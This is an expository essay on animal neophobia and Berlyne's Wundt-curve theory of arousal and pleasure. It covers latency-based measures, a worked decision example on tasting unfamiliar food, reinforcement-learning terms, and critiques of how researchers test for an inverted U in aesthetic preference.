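# Neophobia, the Wundt curve and the balance of curiosity against danger

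## What novelty offers and what it threatens

Neophobia is avoiding something, or being slow to approach it, because it is new. Neophilia is being attracted to something for the same reason. An animal that investigates an unfamiliar place or object may find food, shelter or a mate, but it may also meet a predator or a hostile member of its own species. *The exploratory behaviour of rats in the hole-board apparatus* (Brown and Nemes, 2008) describes this conflict as a balance between neophilic and neophobic tendencies. Ecologists and psychologists have studied that balance for decades, and it also matters in reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error.

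*Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment* (Modlinska and Stryjek, 2016) reports an experiment on a colony of about fifty wild brown rats on a farm outside Warsaw. Each day the rats got two bowls of pellets. One held plain pellets they had known for months, and the other held the same pellets coated in a new spice (cocoa, cardamom, allspice, curry or winter savory), with each spice used for five days running. The rats sniffed the spiced pellets and left without taking one much more often than they did at the plain bowl, and they took longer to carry the spiced pellets off. By the third day of a new flavour, the researchers could no longer detect a delay.

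A rat has good reason to hesitate over unfamiliar food. *Emesis in Rodents* (De Sousa, Nemoto and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than a century of reports and concluded that nobody has proven that rodents can vomit, so a rat that swallows poison probably cannot throw it up. But an omnivore that refused every unfamiliar food would go hungry whenever the familiar ones ran out.

### What makes a thing new

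Novelty is the degree to which a thing, place, food or combination of these differs from what the individual has met before. The plain pellets, for example, were familiar to the Warsaw rats only because the researchers had supplied them for four months. A rat from the next farm might have treated the food in both bowls as new.

Novelty also comes in degrees. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, go further and argue that no animal ever perceives a stimulus as completely new, because the brain immediately relates it to past experiences, much as a person looking at an inkblot sees a moth or two faces. Some evidence from house sparrows fits this view. In *Behavioral responses to a series of similar but distinct novel objects*, sparrows found a different object by their food on successive days and grew less wary as the series went on, although each object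 was new to them. What they carried over from one object to the next may have been only a general lesson that odd things near the food dish do no harm.

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, distinguish novelty from surprise, which people often conflate, including in research. To recognise novelty, an animal must in some way check its memory for earlier encounters, whereas surprise requires only an expectation that turns out wrong. A rat that finds its usual bowl empty for the first time in months may be surprised, even though it has seen the bowl, and an empty floor, many times. Someone visiting a foreign city may see new streets without surprise, because they expected the streets to be unfamiliar.

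Experimenters usually introduce one kind of novelty and keep the rest of the scene familiar. They test fear of new objects by putting an unfamiliar object beside familiar food in the animal's own cage, fear of new foods by changing the food but not the dish or cage, and fear of new places by opening a door to a space the animal has never entered. In some experiments, only the arrangement of familiar things changes. *Perspectives on Episodic-Like and Episodic Memory* describes how rats and mice explore a known object more when it appears in a different place, so the combination of object and place can count as new even when neither is new by itself. The setting also affects wariness. In *Avoidance of New Objects by the Black Rat, Rattus rattus* (Wallace and Barnett, 1990), black rats were slow to approach a new object in a previously empty spot but not one that had replaced another object.

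These distinctions matter because an animal that fears one kind of novelty often does not fear the others to the same extent. Norway rats eagerly explore new surroundings but are cautious of new objects, according to *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet*. Dusang, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*, tested 26 wild-caught house sparrows with new objects at the food dish and, in a separate week, with familiar food in an unfamiliar cage. Birds that were slow to approach an object were also slow to feed beside it (a correlation of 0.95), and birds that were slow to enter the new cage were slow to feed in it (0.73). No correlation between the two tests reached 0.4, and none was statistically significant. Dusang and colleagues concede that with 26 birds they could have missed a modest link, but the experiment does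 rule out using one test as a substitute for the other.

The kinds also overlap. Dorfman and colleagues ask whether a raven that shuns a scarecrow is avoiding an unknown object or an unknown predator, and nobody can tell without knowing what the raven takes the scarecrow to be. Fear of a new food can be similarly hard to separate from fear of a new object. A rat afraid to eat a new food typically nibbles a small sample, leaves, and eats more later if it has not fallen ill. The Warsaw rats never sampled the spiced pellets this way, and once they started taking them, they carried them off at the normal pace. Modlinska and Stryjek concluded that the rats had been wary of the pellets more as unfamiliar objects than as something to eat.

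### Neophobia, neophilia and their look-alikes

Researchers have no agreed definition of neophobia. The most important words in the definition given above are "because it is new". Fox urine frightens a young rat the first time it smells it, but an equally unfamiliar smell that rats have no inborn fear of might not. Similarly, Dorfman and colleagues note that a person who refused to approach a three-headed dragon would be responding to more than its newness. Their own theory makes this distinction less clear, though, because they argue that the fear of new things comes from inborn fears and from past frights that the animal has extended to similar things.

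General fearfulness is hard to separate from neophobia, because an animal that avoids a new object may be jumpy about everything, including the cage and the experimenter. *Factors influencing neophobia and its short-term repeatability in the Florida Scrub-Jay* compared how long jays hesitated near a new object with how long they took to enter a baited trap the day after researchers had caught and banded them. The two times were unrelated, which the paper presents as a sign that neophobia and fear are distinct. This evidence is weak because the jays' reactions to new objects were also inconsistent from one trial to the next, and such an unreliable measure is unlikely to correlate with a measure of fear even if the two traits are related.

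An inactive or uninterested animal can also be mistaken for a neophobic one. If an experimenter puts a strange object on an empty table and a bird ignores it, the bird may be afraid, resting, or not curious. Without food or another attraction, an animal has no reason to approach except interest in the object, so the test measures neophilia, and a low score means little neophilia rather than strong neophobia. *Persistence associated with extractive foraging explains variation in innovation in Darwin's finches* describes a design that separates the two. Each finch first encountered its feeding dish with no object beside it. In the neophobia test, before the first meal of the day, the dish stood next to a toy robot. In the neophilia test, after the bird had eaten, a plastic brush lay on the table without food.

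The opposite error is to see curiosity where there is none. Some of the sparrows that Dusang and colleagues tested went straight into the unfamiliar cage and never touched the food there. They may have been exploring or looking for a way out, and an observer cannot easily tell which.

A species can show both strong neophilia and strong neophobia. *Relationships between juvenile object exploration and ecological specialisation in songbirds* reports that young songbirds approach and handle all kinds of objects, while independent adults tend to hesitate even when the object is beside attractive food. The amount of novelty may also matter, since the psychologist Daniel Berlyne theorized that moderate novelty pleases and extreme novelty repels.

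### Latency, with and without the new object

The usual measure of neophobia is latency, the time an animal takes to approach or touch something. In the standard test the experimenter sets down familiar food and times how long the animal takes to reach it, then repeats the procedure on another occasion with an unfamiliar object alongside. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, did this with 1,439 birds of 136 species. Subtraction then gives a score:

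neophobia score = latency with the new object − latency without it

In *Constitutive gene expression differs in three brain regions important for cognition*, the 15 house sparrows took an average of 94 seconds to feed from the plain dish and 1,031 seconds with a new object present. The time varied greatly with the object, averaging 2,275 seconds for a keychain and 212 for an egg.

The subtraction helps because birds differ in how quickly they feed even when no object is present. If one bird feeds after 20 seconds from a plain dish and after 80 with an object beside it, while another takes 600 and 660 seconds, the object has delayed each by one minute. Using only the times with the object, the slower bird would look eight times as fearful. It may be less hungry, less active or uneasy in the cage, but those differences already affect its 600-second time at the plain dish.

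Hunger is a confound in tests of neophobia. *Captive house sparrows (Passer domesticus) show little evidence of seasonality* reports that birds caught and tested in October reached unmodified dishes faster than birds from other times of year, which suggests they were hungrier. The extra delay caused by a new object, however, showed little seasonal pattern. A researcher who looked only at raw times could have mistaken the difference in appetite for a difference in neophobia.

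The control trial has to copy everything except the novel object. In *Host personality predicts cuckoo egg rejection in Daurian redstarts Phoenicurus auroreus*, researchers tapped on a nest-box to make the female leave, placed a coloured ping-pong ball on top and timed her return. They repeated this without the ball on another day, because the person's presence alone might keep a bird away. *The "Seven Deadly Sins" of Neophobia Experimental Design* lists missing controls among the field's common faults, along with uneven motivation and too little time for animals to get used to the test setting.

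The difference score has limits. Miller and colleagues also analysed the raw times, because an extra minute may mean something different for an animal that normally feeds at once than for one that normally waits. If an animal has not fed when the trial ends, its score is only a lower bound, since it might have fed a minute later or never. Very strong hunger can shrink the difference almost to nothing. In the seasonal study, one group of July sparrows went to the dish within seconds whether or not an object was there, though a second July group did not repeat the result. The score also combines the effects of fear, which holds the animal back, and any curiosity about the object, which draws it forward, so it cannot measure either one separately.

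### Refusing, eating or tasting

A long latency can also hide a cautious animal's most useful behavior, which is learning more at low risk. Suppose an animal meets an unknown food. With probability 0.5 the food is good and a meal of it is worth 10 units. With probability 0.02 it is deadly, and the animal loses the rest of its life, worth 1,000 units. Otherwise the food is harmless and worthless. A small taste reveals whether the food is good and carries a death risk of only 0.002.

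| Choice | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat a full meal at once | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | −15 |
| Taste, then eat only if good | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 | +3 |

Eating at once is not worth the risk, even though the food is twenty-five times as likely to be good as deadly, so an animal that could only eat or refuse should refuse. Tasting the food first is better than either, because it keeps the whole expected gain and removes nine-tenths of the danger. Caution can therefore mean sampling in small steps rather than refusing.

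The result depends on the numbers. For a single meal, tasting is better than refusal if the probability that the taste kills is below 0.005. If the food will last for five meals, tasting is worth 25 − 2 = 23, and even a reckless first meal is better than refusal, at 25 − 20 = 5, provided that a survivor then knows whether the food is good. An animal that has found a lasting supply therefore has more reason to investigate than one that has found a scrap.

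The taste must also be informative. In the example, a deadly food kills at the first taste with probability 0.002, which leaves a probability of 0.018 that the food is deadly and the animal survives the taste. If a fraction *m* of those foods give no warning, the animal goes on to eat a fatal meal, for an expected loss of 0.018 × *m* × 1,000 = 18*m*. The net value of tasting falls to 3 − 18*m*, so refusal is the better choice if more than one in six of those foods give no warning. Waiting after a taste matters for the same reason. Rats can learn to avoid a food that makes them ill up to about six hours later, so a rat that waits gains far more protection than one that keeps eating.

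### Terms from reinforcement learning

The same example illustrates the terms computer scientists use for such choices. An agent is whatever makes the choice, such as a rat or a program. A reward is the immediate benefit or harm that follows an action, such as the 10 units from a good meal. Value is the total reward an agent can expect from a situation or action over the long run, so the plan of tasting first has a value of 3 even though the taste itself provides no nourishment. A prediction error is the difference between what happens and what the agent expected; an agent that expects 5 units and receives 10 has an error of +5 and raises its estimate. A prior is what the agent believes before it has any experience, here the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. An exploration bonus is extra reward or value an agent gives to an option because it is new or uncertain.

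A bonus of this kind builds in neophilia. Shen et al., in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, observe that research on novelty in reinforcement learning has mostly studied neophilia and paid much less attention to neophobia. The size of the bonus can determine whether the agent survives. If the bonus applies only to the unknown meal and exceeds 18 units, an agent that maximises value will skip the taste and eat the meal at once.

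## Berlyne's arousal theory and the Wundt curve

An exploration bonus usually grows with novelty or uncertainty, and it never turns into a penalty. Berlyne proposed instead that, in animals and people, attraction rises with novelty up to a point, then falls, and becomes aversion when novelty is high. He took this shape from a curve published in 1874 by the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, which described the strength of sensations rather than novelty.

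### Wundt's curve

Wundt argued in *Grundzüge der physiologischen Psychologie* that any sensation hurts if it is strong enough, and that the displeasure grows until the sense reaches its upper limit. As the intensity falls, displeasure must shrink to a point of indifference, and Wundt expected pleasure below that point. He cited tickling, moderate muscular effort, and single tones or colours, which please at moderate strength and become painful when very intense. His curve therefore begins with almost no pleasure at the faintest detectable stimulus, rises to a maximum, then falls through indifference to the greatest displeasure.

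Wundt drew the curve as a sketch, not a plot of measurements. He admitted that the indifference point was hard to find by observation, and he located the peak by argument. Pleasure fades when a sensation stays the same, so he thought it should be greatest at the strengths where people notice changes best. He compared this to wealth, arguing that one extra thaler means as much to someone with 100 as ten do to someone with 1,000, and that people of moderate means are best placed to enjoy their gains. This analogy is weak evidence about tones or tastes.

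Wundt also held that no taste or smell is pleasant or unpleasant at every strength. Bitterness stops being repulsive when it is faint, and some substances that stink when concentrated serve as perfumes when diluted. Each quality is most pleasant at its own strength, so a bitter taste may already be very unpleasant at a strength where a sweet one is near its best. Later experiments did not fully support this. *Quantitative and Qualitative Sources of Affect* (Iran-Nejad and Ortony, 1983) cites taste research in which bitter quinine was not pleasant at any concentration.

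### From intensity to arousal potential

Berlyne kept Wundt's curve but replaced intensity on the horizontal axis with arousal potential, a stimulus's total power to excite the nervous system. *Berlyne Revisited* (Marin, Lampatz and colleagues, 2016) lists the three groups of properties that contribute to it. Psychophysical properties include loudness and brightness. Ecological properties are links to things that matter for survival, such as food or danger. Collative variables, which Berlyne thought the most powerful group, depend on comparison and include novelty, complexity, surprise and uncertainty.

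"Collative" comes from "collate", to put things side by side. Novelty and surprise depend on comparing a thing with memory or expectation, and complexity depends on comparing its parts with one another. Berlyne attributed the effect of these variables to conflict. According to *Conflict and Arousal* (Scientific American, 1966), ambiguous, surprising or complex stimuli produce inner conflicts that help to arouse the individual. For example, a rat that finds a strange box beside its food may be ready both to sniff it and to run.

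The new axis made the curve depend on the individual's history, as novelty does, which makes the theory relevant to neophobia. The axis also makes the theory harder to test, because there is no common unit for adding loudness to novelty.

Berlyne assumed that arousal from different sources adds up. Martindale and colleagues point out that more arousal from one source should therefore lower the preferred amount from the others. An animal in an unfamiliar, noisy room should prefer a fairly dull object, whereas in its home cage it should prefer something stranger.

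### Examining a thing and looking for something to do

Berlyne divided exploration into two kinds. In specific exploration, an animal examines something it does not understand to get information about it, whether or not the thing pleases it. In diversive exploration, an animal with nothing in particular to find out looks for stimulation from any source, as a bored person does when flicking through television channels.

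Wohlwill, in *Amount of stimulus exploration and preference as differential functions of stimulus complexity* (1968), measured attention and liking separately. He showed 28 students photographs of landscapes and towns, and slides of modern paintings. Judges had rated the complexity of each image by how much variation it contained. Each slide appeared for half a second, as many times as the student wanted. The students then saw the slides again, without a time limit, and rated how much they liked them. They asked to see the more complex slides more often, but liked those of middling complexity most. They viewed Fernand Léger's *New York*, the most complex painting, more often than any other painting, 8.25 times on average, but rated their liking for it at only 3.93 out of 7, below several simpler ones.

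Looking increased with complexity, but liking peaked and then fell, so an experimenter who measured only looking would have concluded that more complexity is always better. The results for the photographs were less orderly than those for the paintings, with an unexplained dip in both measures at the fifth of seven levels. The slides were harmless, so the students had no reason to stop looking at a picture merely because it was strange, whereas a rat that approaches a strange object takes a risk.

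### Relief from arousal, and the pleasure of a little more

Berlyne (1966) recalled in *Curiosity and Exploration* that psychologists largely ignored exploration until about 1950. The first demonstrations of how strongly it drives animals unsettled the theories of the day. The leading theory, Clark Hull's, held that animals learn whatever reduces a drive such as hunger or thirst. At first, Berlyne fitted curiosity into this theory. His 1954 definition, quoted in *Competence Motivation*, made curiosity a drive that new stimuli arouse and continued exposure reduces.

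His 1960 book, *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity*, developed this into a theory in which high arousal is unpleasant and whatever lowers it is rewarding. A strange object raises arousal. As the animal examines it, the strangeness wears off and the animal feels better. Boredom was a difficulty for the theory, since a bored animal seeks excitement. Berlyne answered that monotony also raises arousal, so moderate stimulation keeps it lowest.

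On this account, curiosity is like an itch that an animal acts to relieve, which leaves neophobia unexplained. An animal can end the arousal that a strange object causes by examining it or by running away. Both responses bring relief, so relief alone cannot explain why one rat approaches and another flees.

In *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971), Berlyne accepted that a rise in arousal can itself be pleasant. Iran-Nejad and Ortony quote his later summary, in which pleasure can come from a moderate increase in arousal or from a decrease when arousal has become uncomfortably high. An animal can therefore have a reason to explore without first being uncomfortable. By then Berlyne had moved far from Hull's theory. *Berlyne's theoretical contributions to psychology* describes him as having dismantled and replaced each element of the theory he began with.

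### Adding reward and aversion

In 1971, Berlyne derived Wundt's curve from two systems in the brain. He drew on experiments in which rats worked to switch on electrical stimulation at some places in the brain and to switch it off at others. He supposed that a reward system starts responding at low levels of arousal potential and an aversion system only at higher ones. In his model, each system's output rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, and hedonic value is the reward system's output minus the aversion system's.

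An illustrative formula shows how the subtraction works. Let *a* be arousal potential, and let S(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at *x* = 0. Then hedonic value is

H(*a*) = S(*a* − 2) − 1.5 S(*a* − 5)

The reward system reaches half strength at *a* = 2 and the aversion system at *a* = 5. These values do not come from an experiment. The last column of the table shows the result for an individual whose aversion system reaches half strength at *a* = 4.

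| Arousal potential | Reward | Aversion | Hedonic value | Hedonic value, aversion threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.43 | −0.43 | −0.48 |

Hedonic value peaks at an arousal potential of about 3.2 and crosses zero at about 5.6. The curve has a peak because aversion has a higher threshold than reward, so reward starts to rise at a lower arousal potential. The curve falls below zero because aversion has a maximum of 1.5, compared with 1 for reward. If both had a maximum of 1, the curve would fall towards zero at high arousal potential but never cross it, and extreme novelty would leave the animal indifferent.

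Lowering the aversion threshold from 5 to 4 moves the peak from about 3.2 to about 2.6, which is a simple way to model a timid individual. An animal with the original threshold finds an object with an arousal potential of 5 mildly attractive, while the timid one avoids it. Keeping the threshold at 5 but weakening the reward system by 30 percent also moves the peak left, to about 2.9, and makes the same object slightly aversive (−0.08). This third animal is no more fearful than the first but finds novelty less rewarding. Someone who sees only that an animal keeps away cannot tell which change is responsible, and the latency scores in tests of neophobia have the same problem.

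### What repetition does

Each encounter makes a thing less novel and so lowers its arousal potential. The formula predicts that this will have opposite effects on simple and complex things. If a complex picture's arousal potential falls from 5 to 3, its hedonic value rises from 0.20 to 0.55. If a simple picture's arousal potential falls from 3 to 1, its hedonic value drops from 0.55 to 0.24.

Berlyne tested effects of this kind in the five experiments of *Novelty, Complexity, and Hedonic Value* (1970), in which people rated images as they became familiar. Simple images became less pleasant with repetition, while complex ones declined less and some became more pleasant. Images also lost their appeal faster when the same one was shown repeatedly than when several were mixed in a sequence.

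He proposed two opposing factors to explain this. Positive habituation makes a stimulus more pleasant as repeated contact removes an excess of novelty, and tedium makes it less pleasant as the person tires of it. Complex things have more novelty to lose, so positive habituation can outweigh tedium for longer. The proposal could also reconcile such results with the psychologist Robert Zajonc's finding that people come to like things merely by seeing them often. But two opposing factors can fit almost any result unless the researcher says beforehand when one will overtake the other. The excess that wears off also need not have been fear, since a complicated image may simply become easier to take in.

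### Whether there is one arousal

The single axis requires arousal to be one quantity that a loud noise, a puzzle and a predator all affect. This looked reasonable after 1949, when Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun reported that stimulating the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem, switched the brain's electrical activity to a waking pattern. Physiologists then found that the signs of arousal do not always change together. The book Berlyne left unfinished at his death cites a 1962 report in *Nature* on animals that looked awake in their brain activity or their behaviour, but not both.

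In a 1966 review that Berlyne cited, Frances Graham and Rachel Clifton concluded that the heart tends to slow when a person turns attention to something new and to speed up in a defensive reaction. If fear were simply more of the same arousal as interest, heart rate should change in the same direction in both.

Gehm and Scherer describe how Wundt himself had moved by 1905 from a single scale to three dimensions of feeling: pleasant or unpleasant, excited or calm, and tense or relieved. On this view, a person can be excited and happy or excited and miserable. According to a reference article from EBSCO, other theorists similarly argued that low arousal can be boredom or relaxation, and high arousal can be anxiety or excitement, depending on the situation.

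Marin and colleagues say that neurophysiological research has not supported Berlyne's concept of arousal, but they do not think this refutes the whole theory. People report feeling more aroused by more complex things. When 77 women rated 92 short pieces of music, the correlation between complexity and felt arousal exceeded 0.85. The link from arousal to pleasure has much less support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics* reports that researchers in that field have mostly abandoned the theory after mixed results.

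### Whether the falling arm means danger

The rising part of the curve can be read as curiosity and the falling part as fear, since Berlyne's ecological variables allow a sign of danger to raise arousal potential. But the collative variables don't explain why an animal avoids a predator it knows well. Such a predator is neither novel nor surprising, and may be no more complex than a harmless animal of the same size. The theory has to explain the avoidance entirely by what the predator means to the animal.

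Iran-Nejad and Ortony tested whether the amount of surprise can determine if it is pleasant or unpleasant. Sixty high-school students read a story about a nurse who stops for petrol at night and follows the attendant into his office, apparently at risk of attack. In one ending, the attendant is protecting her from what he thinks is an intruder in her car but is actually a lost dog. In the other, police find heroin in the car and arrest her. Half of the students read earlier hints that made the ending more predictable. With the hints, the two endings scored almost the same for pleasantness on a scale from 1 to 10, at 4.93 for the dog ending and 5.13 for the arrest. Without the hints, the dog ending scored 7.60 and the arrest 3.53, although the students judged the two endings about equally unexpected.

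Surprise seems to have amplified whatever was good or bad about the ending. That counts strongly against a theory in which unexpectedness alone determines whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant. It counts less against Berlyne's theory, because unexpectedness is only one of the things that contribute to arousal potential, and the experiment did not measure arousal. Berlyne could reply that an arrest is more arousing than a dog and so lies further to the right on the curve.

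Iran-Nejad and Ortony discuss a complaint by the psychologists Hal Arkes and John Garske that researchers rarely say in advance where a person's optimum lies. Without that prediction, a defender of the Wundt curve can always explain away a result that shows only part of it. If liking only rises, the defender can say that every stimulus fell below the optimum, and if it only falls, that every stimulus lay above it. To use the curve as an account of danger, a researcher would have to measure the threat separately from the dislike that the threat is supposed to explain.

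### The same curve without fear

William Dember and Robert Earl published an alternative in 1957. In their theory, each individual has a preferred level of complexity, which reflects what it can already handle, and it attends most to things slightly above that level, which they called pacers. As the individual masters a pacer, its preferred level rises and it moves on to something harder. It neglects simple things because it has nothing left to learn from them, and very complex things because it can't yet make sense of them. The theory therefore predicts a hump in the graph of attention against complexity without any role for fear.

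Wohlwill describes experiments by Paul Vitz in which the complexity that people liked best in sequences of tones varied with their musical training and shifted as they heard more. A preference for simple things may therefore be a sign of inexperience rather than timidity. In principle, an experimenter could distinguish the two explanations with a drug that reduces anxiety. The drug should make a timid animal prefer more complexity at once, whereas an inexperienced animal should still need practice.

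The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea a more exact form in the 1990s. On his account the reward comes from learning progress, the amount by which a learner's predictions improve:

learning progress = earlier prediction error − present prediction error

Suppose a listener keeps trying to guess the next note in three recordings, and a researcher counts the wrong guesses per hundred notes at the start and after an hour.

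| Recording | Errors at first | Errors after an hour | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One note, repeated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An unfamiliar tune | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Random notes | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The tune is the most rewarding because it is the only recording with much to learn. The random notes never become predictable, so a learner that seeks progress soon gives up on them, although one that sought prediction error itself would listen forever. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a similar explanation of musical pleasure, in which small or shrinking prediction errors are rewarding. Explanations of this kind produce an inverted U without any system for aversion.

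But being too complex to learn is different from being dangerous. A listener learns nothing from random notes and loses only time, so learning progress falls back to zero and stays there, as in the version of the formula where reward and aversion have equal maximums. A dangerous thing can kill the animal, and it may also be easy to learn about. A snake that strikes whenever a rat comes within half a metre is highly predictable after a few strikes, and a rat rewarded only for learning progress would be motivated to stay for those strikes. Danger doesn't require complexity either, since a poisoned pellet can look just like a wholesome one.

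The two explanations also predict different behaviour. An animal that cannot make sense of an object should approach it, examine it for a while and lose interest, whereas one that suspects danger should hold back before examining it. The difference is clearer in the standard neophobia test, which places food beside the object. Being unable to learn about the object does not make the food less valuable, so it cannot explain why house sparrows take so much longer to feed when a new object is beside the dish. Time spent inspecting the object could account for some of the delay, but a bird that stays at a distance needs some other reason to leave the food uneaten.

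## Whether liking follows an inverted U

Psychologists disagree about whether the inverted U exists, as well as about whether aversion or failure to learn explains it. A fair test needs stimuli from both ends of the range, such as a single repeated note and near-noise. A steady rise in liking across that whole range would count against the curve, but a steady rise across a narrow range would be weak evidence because every stimulus might lie on the same side of the peak.

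### Testing for a reversal of slope

Researchers have usually looked for the curve by fitting a quadratic equation to people's ratings:

liking = *c* + *ax* + *bx*²

Here *x* is complexity. A researcher who finds a negative, statistically significant *b* reports an inverted U, but a negative *b* shows only that the curve bends downwards, which also happens when liking climbs quickly and then levels off. The invented ratings in this table show the problem.

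| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Fitted quadratic | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

The invented ratings never fall, but the best-fitting quadratic peaks at a complexity of about 5.6 and then declines, and its squared term is significant (*p* is about 0.005). *With or Without U?*, a paper on the same problem in economics, proposes a stricter test, in which the fitted curve must be rising at the lowest value of *x* and falling at the highest. The invented ratings pass that test too, because the test still assumes that the true relationship is quadratic.

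Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, explains what causes the false decline. A quadratic that bends enough to fit a steep rise at the low end has to keep bending, so it turns down at the high end whatever the data there look like. His example is a survey of 188 workers in which supervisors' ratings of creativity seemed to drop with heavy AI use. Many of the workers hardly used AI, and few used it a lot. When Simonsohn removed only the lightest users, the decline among the heaviest users disappeared.

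*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) describes his alternative, which is to fit one straight line to the low values of *x* and another to the high values. An inverted U requires the first line to slope up and the second to slope down, both significantly. With the invented ratings, both lines slope up wherever the break between them falls. An early version of the test gave false alarms about 20 percent of the time in a case where the data were noisier on one side of the break, and Simonsohn corrected this by changing how the test calculates standard errors. Most of the evidence on liking comes from quadratic fits, so a reported inverted U may be a curve that bends but never turns down.

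### Fifty studies or fifteen

In *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert (2017) reviewed 57 studies from 115 years of research on how liking for music depends on familiarity, complexity and similar properties. They classed 50 as compatible with the inverted U, five as mixed and two as completely incompatible. In *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, Gold, Pearce and colleagues cite the same review as finding the curve in only fifteen studies.

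Chmiel and Schubert count fifty studies as compatible with the inverted U, while Gold and colleagues count fifteen. The first count is higher because a study can be included if it shows only part of the curve, with liking only rising or only falling. Gold and colleagues include only studies that show the whole curve. If all fifteen are among the fifty, the other 35 showed only part of it.

The segment rule makes the theory hard to falsify. Rising lines, falling lines and humps all count as support for Berlyne, even when other theories predict them equally well. Only an upright U, in which people like the middle least, would clearly contradict the theory. In Chmiel and Schubert's *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, 94 people heard five pieces ten times each over three weeks. Liking peaked at middling levels of complexity and unusualness, but it rose in a straight line with familiarity.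 The paper treats the results as consistent with Berlyne's curve or a segment of it. However, the straight line does not favour Berlyne's theory over the simpler theory that people like what they know, because both predict it. With only five pieces, one unpopular piece at the complex end could also have produced much of the bend.

A rising or falling segment would be better evidence for the inverted U if researchers predicted it. Suppose the same listeners rate a set of nursery tunes and a set of dense modern works, and a researcher says beforehand that the tunes lie below the peak in complexity and the modern works above it. Liking should then rise with complexity among the tunes and fall with complexity among the modern works. If liking instead fell among the tunes and rose among the modern works, that would refute the prediction, but the segment rule could still count each result separately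 as compatible with the inverted U.

### Meaning, typicality and the question asked

In 1990, Martindale and colleagues published seven experiments on three of Berlyne's predictions: that preference follows an inverted U, that the sources of arousal add up, and that collative properties such as complexity matter most. The results went against Berlyne. Preference tended to rise or fall steadily rather than peak in the middle, and an image's meaningfulness predicted preference better than its complexity did. They argued that people prefer typical members of a category, which could explain some of the inverted Us that other researchers found. A typical house has a middling number of windows, so people who like typical houses will seem to like middling complexity, whatever their level of arousal.

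Complexity also comes in several forms. Van Geert and Wagemans (2018) report in *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation* that studies have found an inverted U between complexity and liking for drawings of house fronts, a steady rise for snowflakes and an upright U for solid objects. They also describe preliminary evidence that appreciation rises with the number and variety of elements in an image but peaks at moderate asymmetry. Many of the older experiments were too small to settle such differences. Nadal and colleagues note that some had as few as eight participants per condition and others only five stimuli.

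Marin and colleagues showed that the answer can also depend on the wording of the question. In their first experiment, 206 women looked at photographs, cartoon versions of those photographs, or paintings, with 96 images in each set. Some women rated how beautiful each image was, others how pleasant their emotional experience was, and the rest how much they liked the image. In the music experiment, women who were not musicians did the same for excerpts of nineteenth-century piano music. The table gives the correlations between complexity and each rating, adjusted for familiarity.

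| Rating | Photographs and cartoons | Paintings | Piano music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | No significant relationship | Rising (0.26) | Inverted U |
| Pleasantness | No significant relationship | No significant relationship (−0.16) | Falling (−0.26) |
| Liking | No significant relationship | No significant relationship | Rising (0.29) |

As the piano music became more complex, ratings followed an inverted U on one question, fell on another and rose on the third. The groups agreed almost perfectly about which excerpts were complex, so differences in how they heard the complexity do not explain these results. A listener can like a turbulent piece without finding the experience pleasant. Berlyne grouped such judgements together as hedonic value, but if a researcher had asked only one of the three questions, the verdict on his theory would have depended on which one.

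These results contain one inverted U, and the evidence for it is weak. The equation for beauty peaks at a complexity of about 4.4 on the seven-point scale, close to the excerpts' average, and explains 11 percent of the variation in beauty. Its squared term is significant, but there was no separate test of whether beauty ratings fall beyond the peak.

### Computed surprise

Gold and colleagues avoided subjective ratings of complexity by using a computer model. They trained it on 903 folk songs and chorale melodies, so that it could estimate the probability of each note from the notes before it. The surprise of a note is then

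surprise = −log₂(probability of the note)

A note with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and a note with a probability of 1/16 has a surprise of 4 bits. The model also computed uncertainty, which is the average surprise expected before the next note arrives. If sixteen notes are equally likely, the uncertainty is 4 bits.

In the first study, 43 people rated their liking for 55 real melodies of about half a minute each, all played on a synthesised flute. The researchers discarded the ratings of any melody that a listener recognised. In the second study, 27 other people heard 12 of the melodies seven times each. The squared terms for surprise and for uncertainty were significant and negative in both studies, and Gold and colleagues concluded that listeners reliably prefer intermediate complexity.

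There is good evidence that liking falls at high surprise, but not that it rises at low surprise. In the first study, the fitted curve (with coefficients for surprise of −0.21 for the linear term and −0.09 for the squared term) peaked 1.2 standard deviations below the average melody, so liking declined across most of the music. Adding the squared term to a straight line raised the variation explained from 25.3 to 26.3 percent. With the melodies sorted into groups, listeners liked the most surprising ones least. However, they did not significantly prefer medium to low surprise among melodies with low uncertainty (*p* = 0.35), and they preferred low surprise among those with high uncertainty. Gold and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little very simple music, such as scales or a repeated note, which a test of the rise would need.

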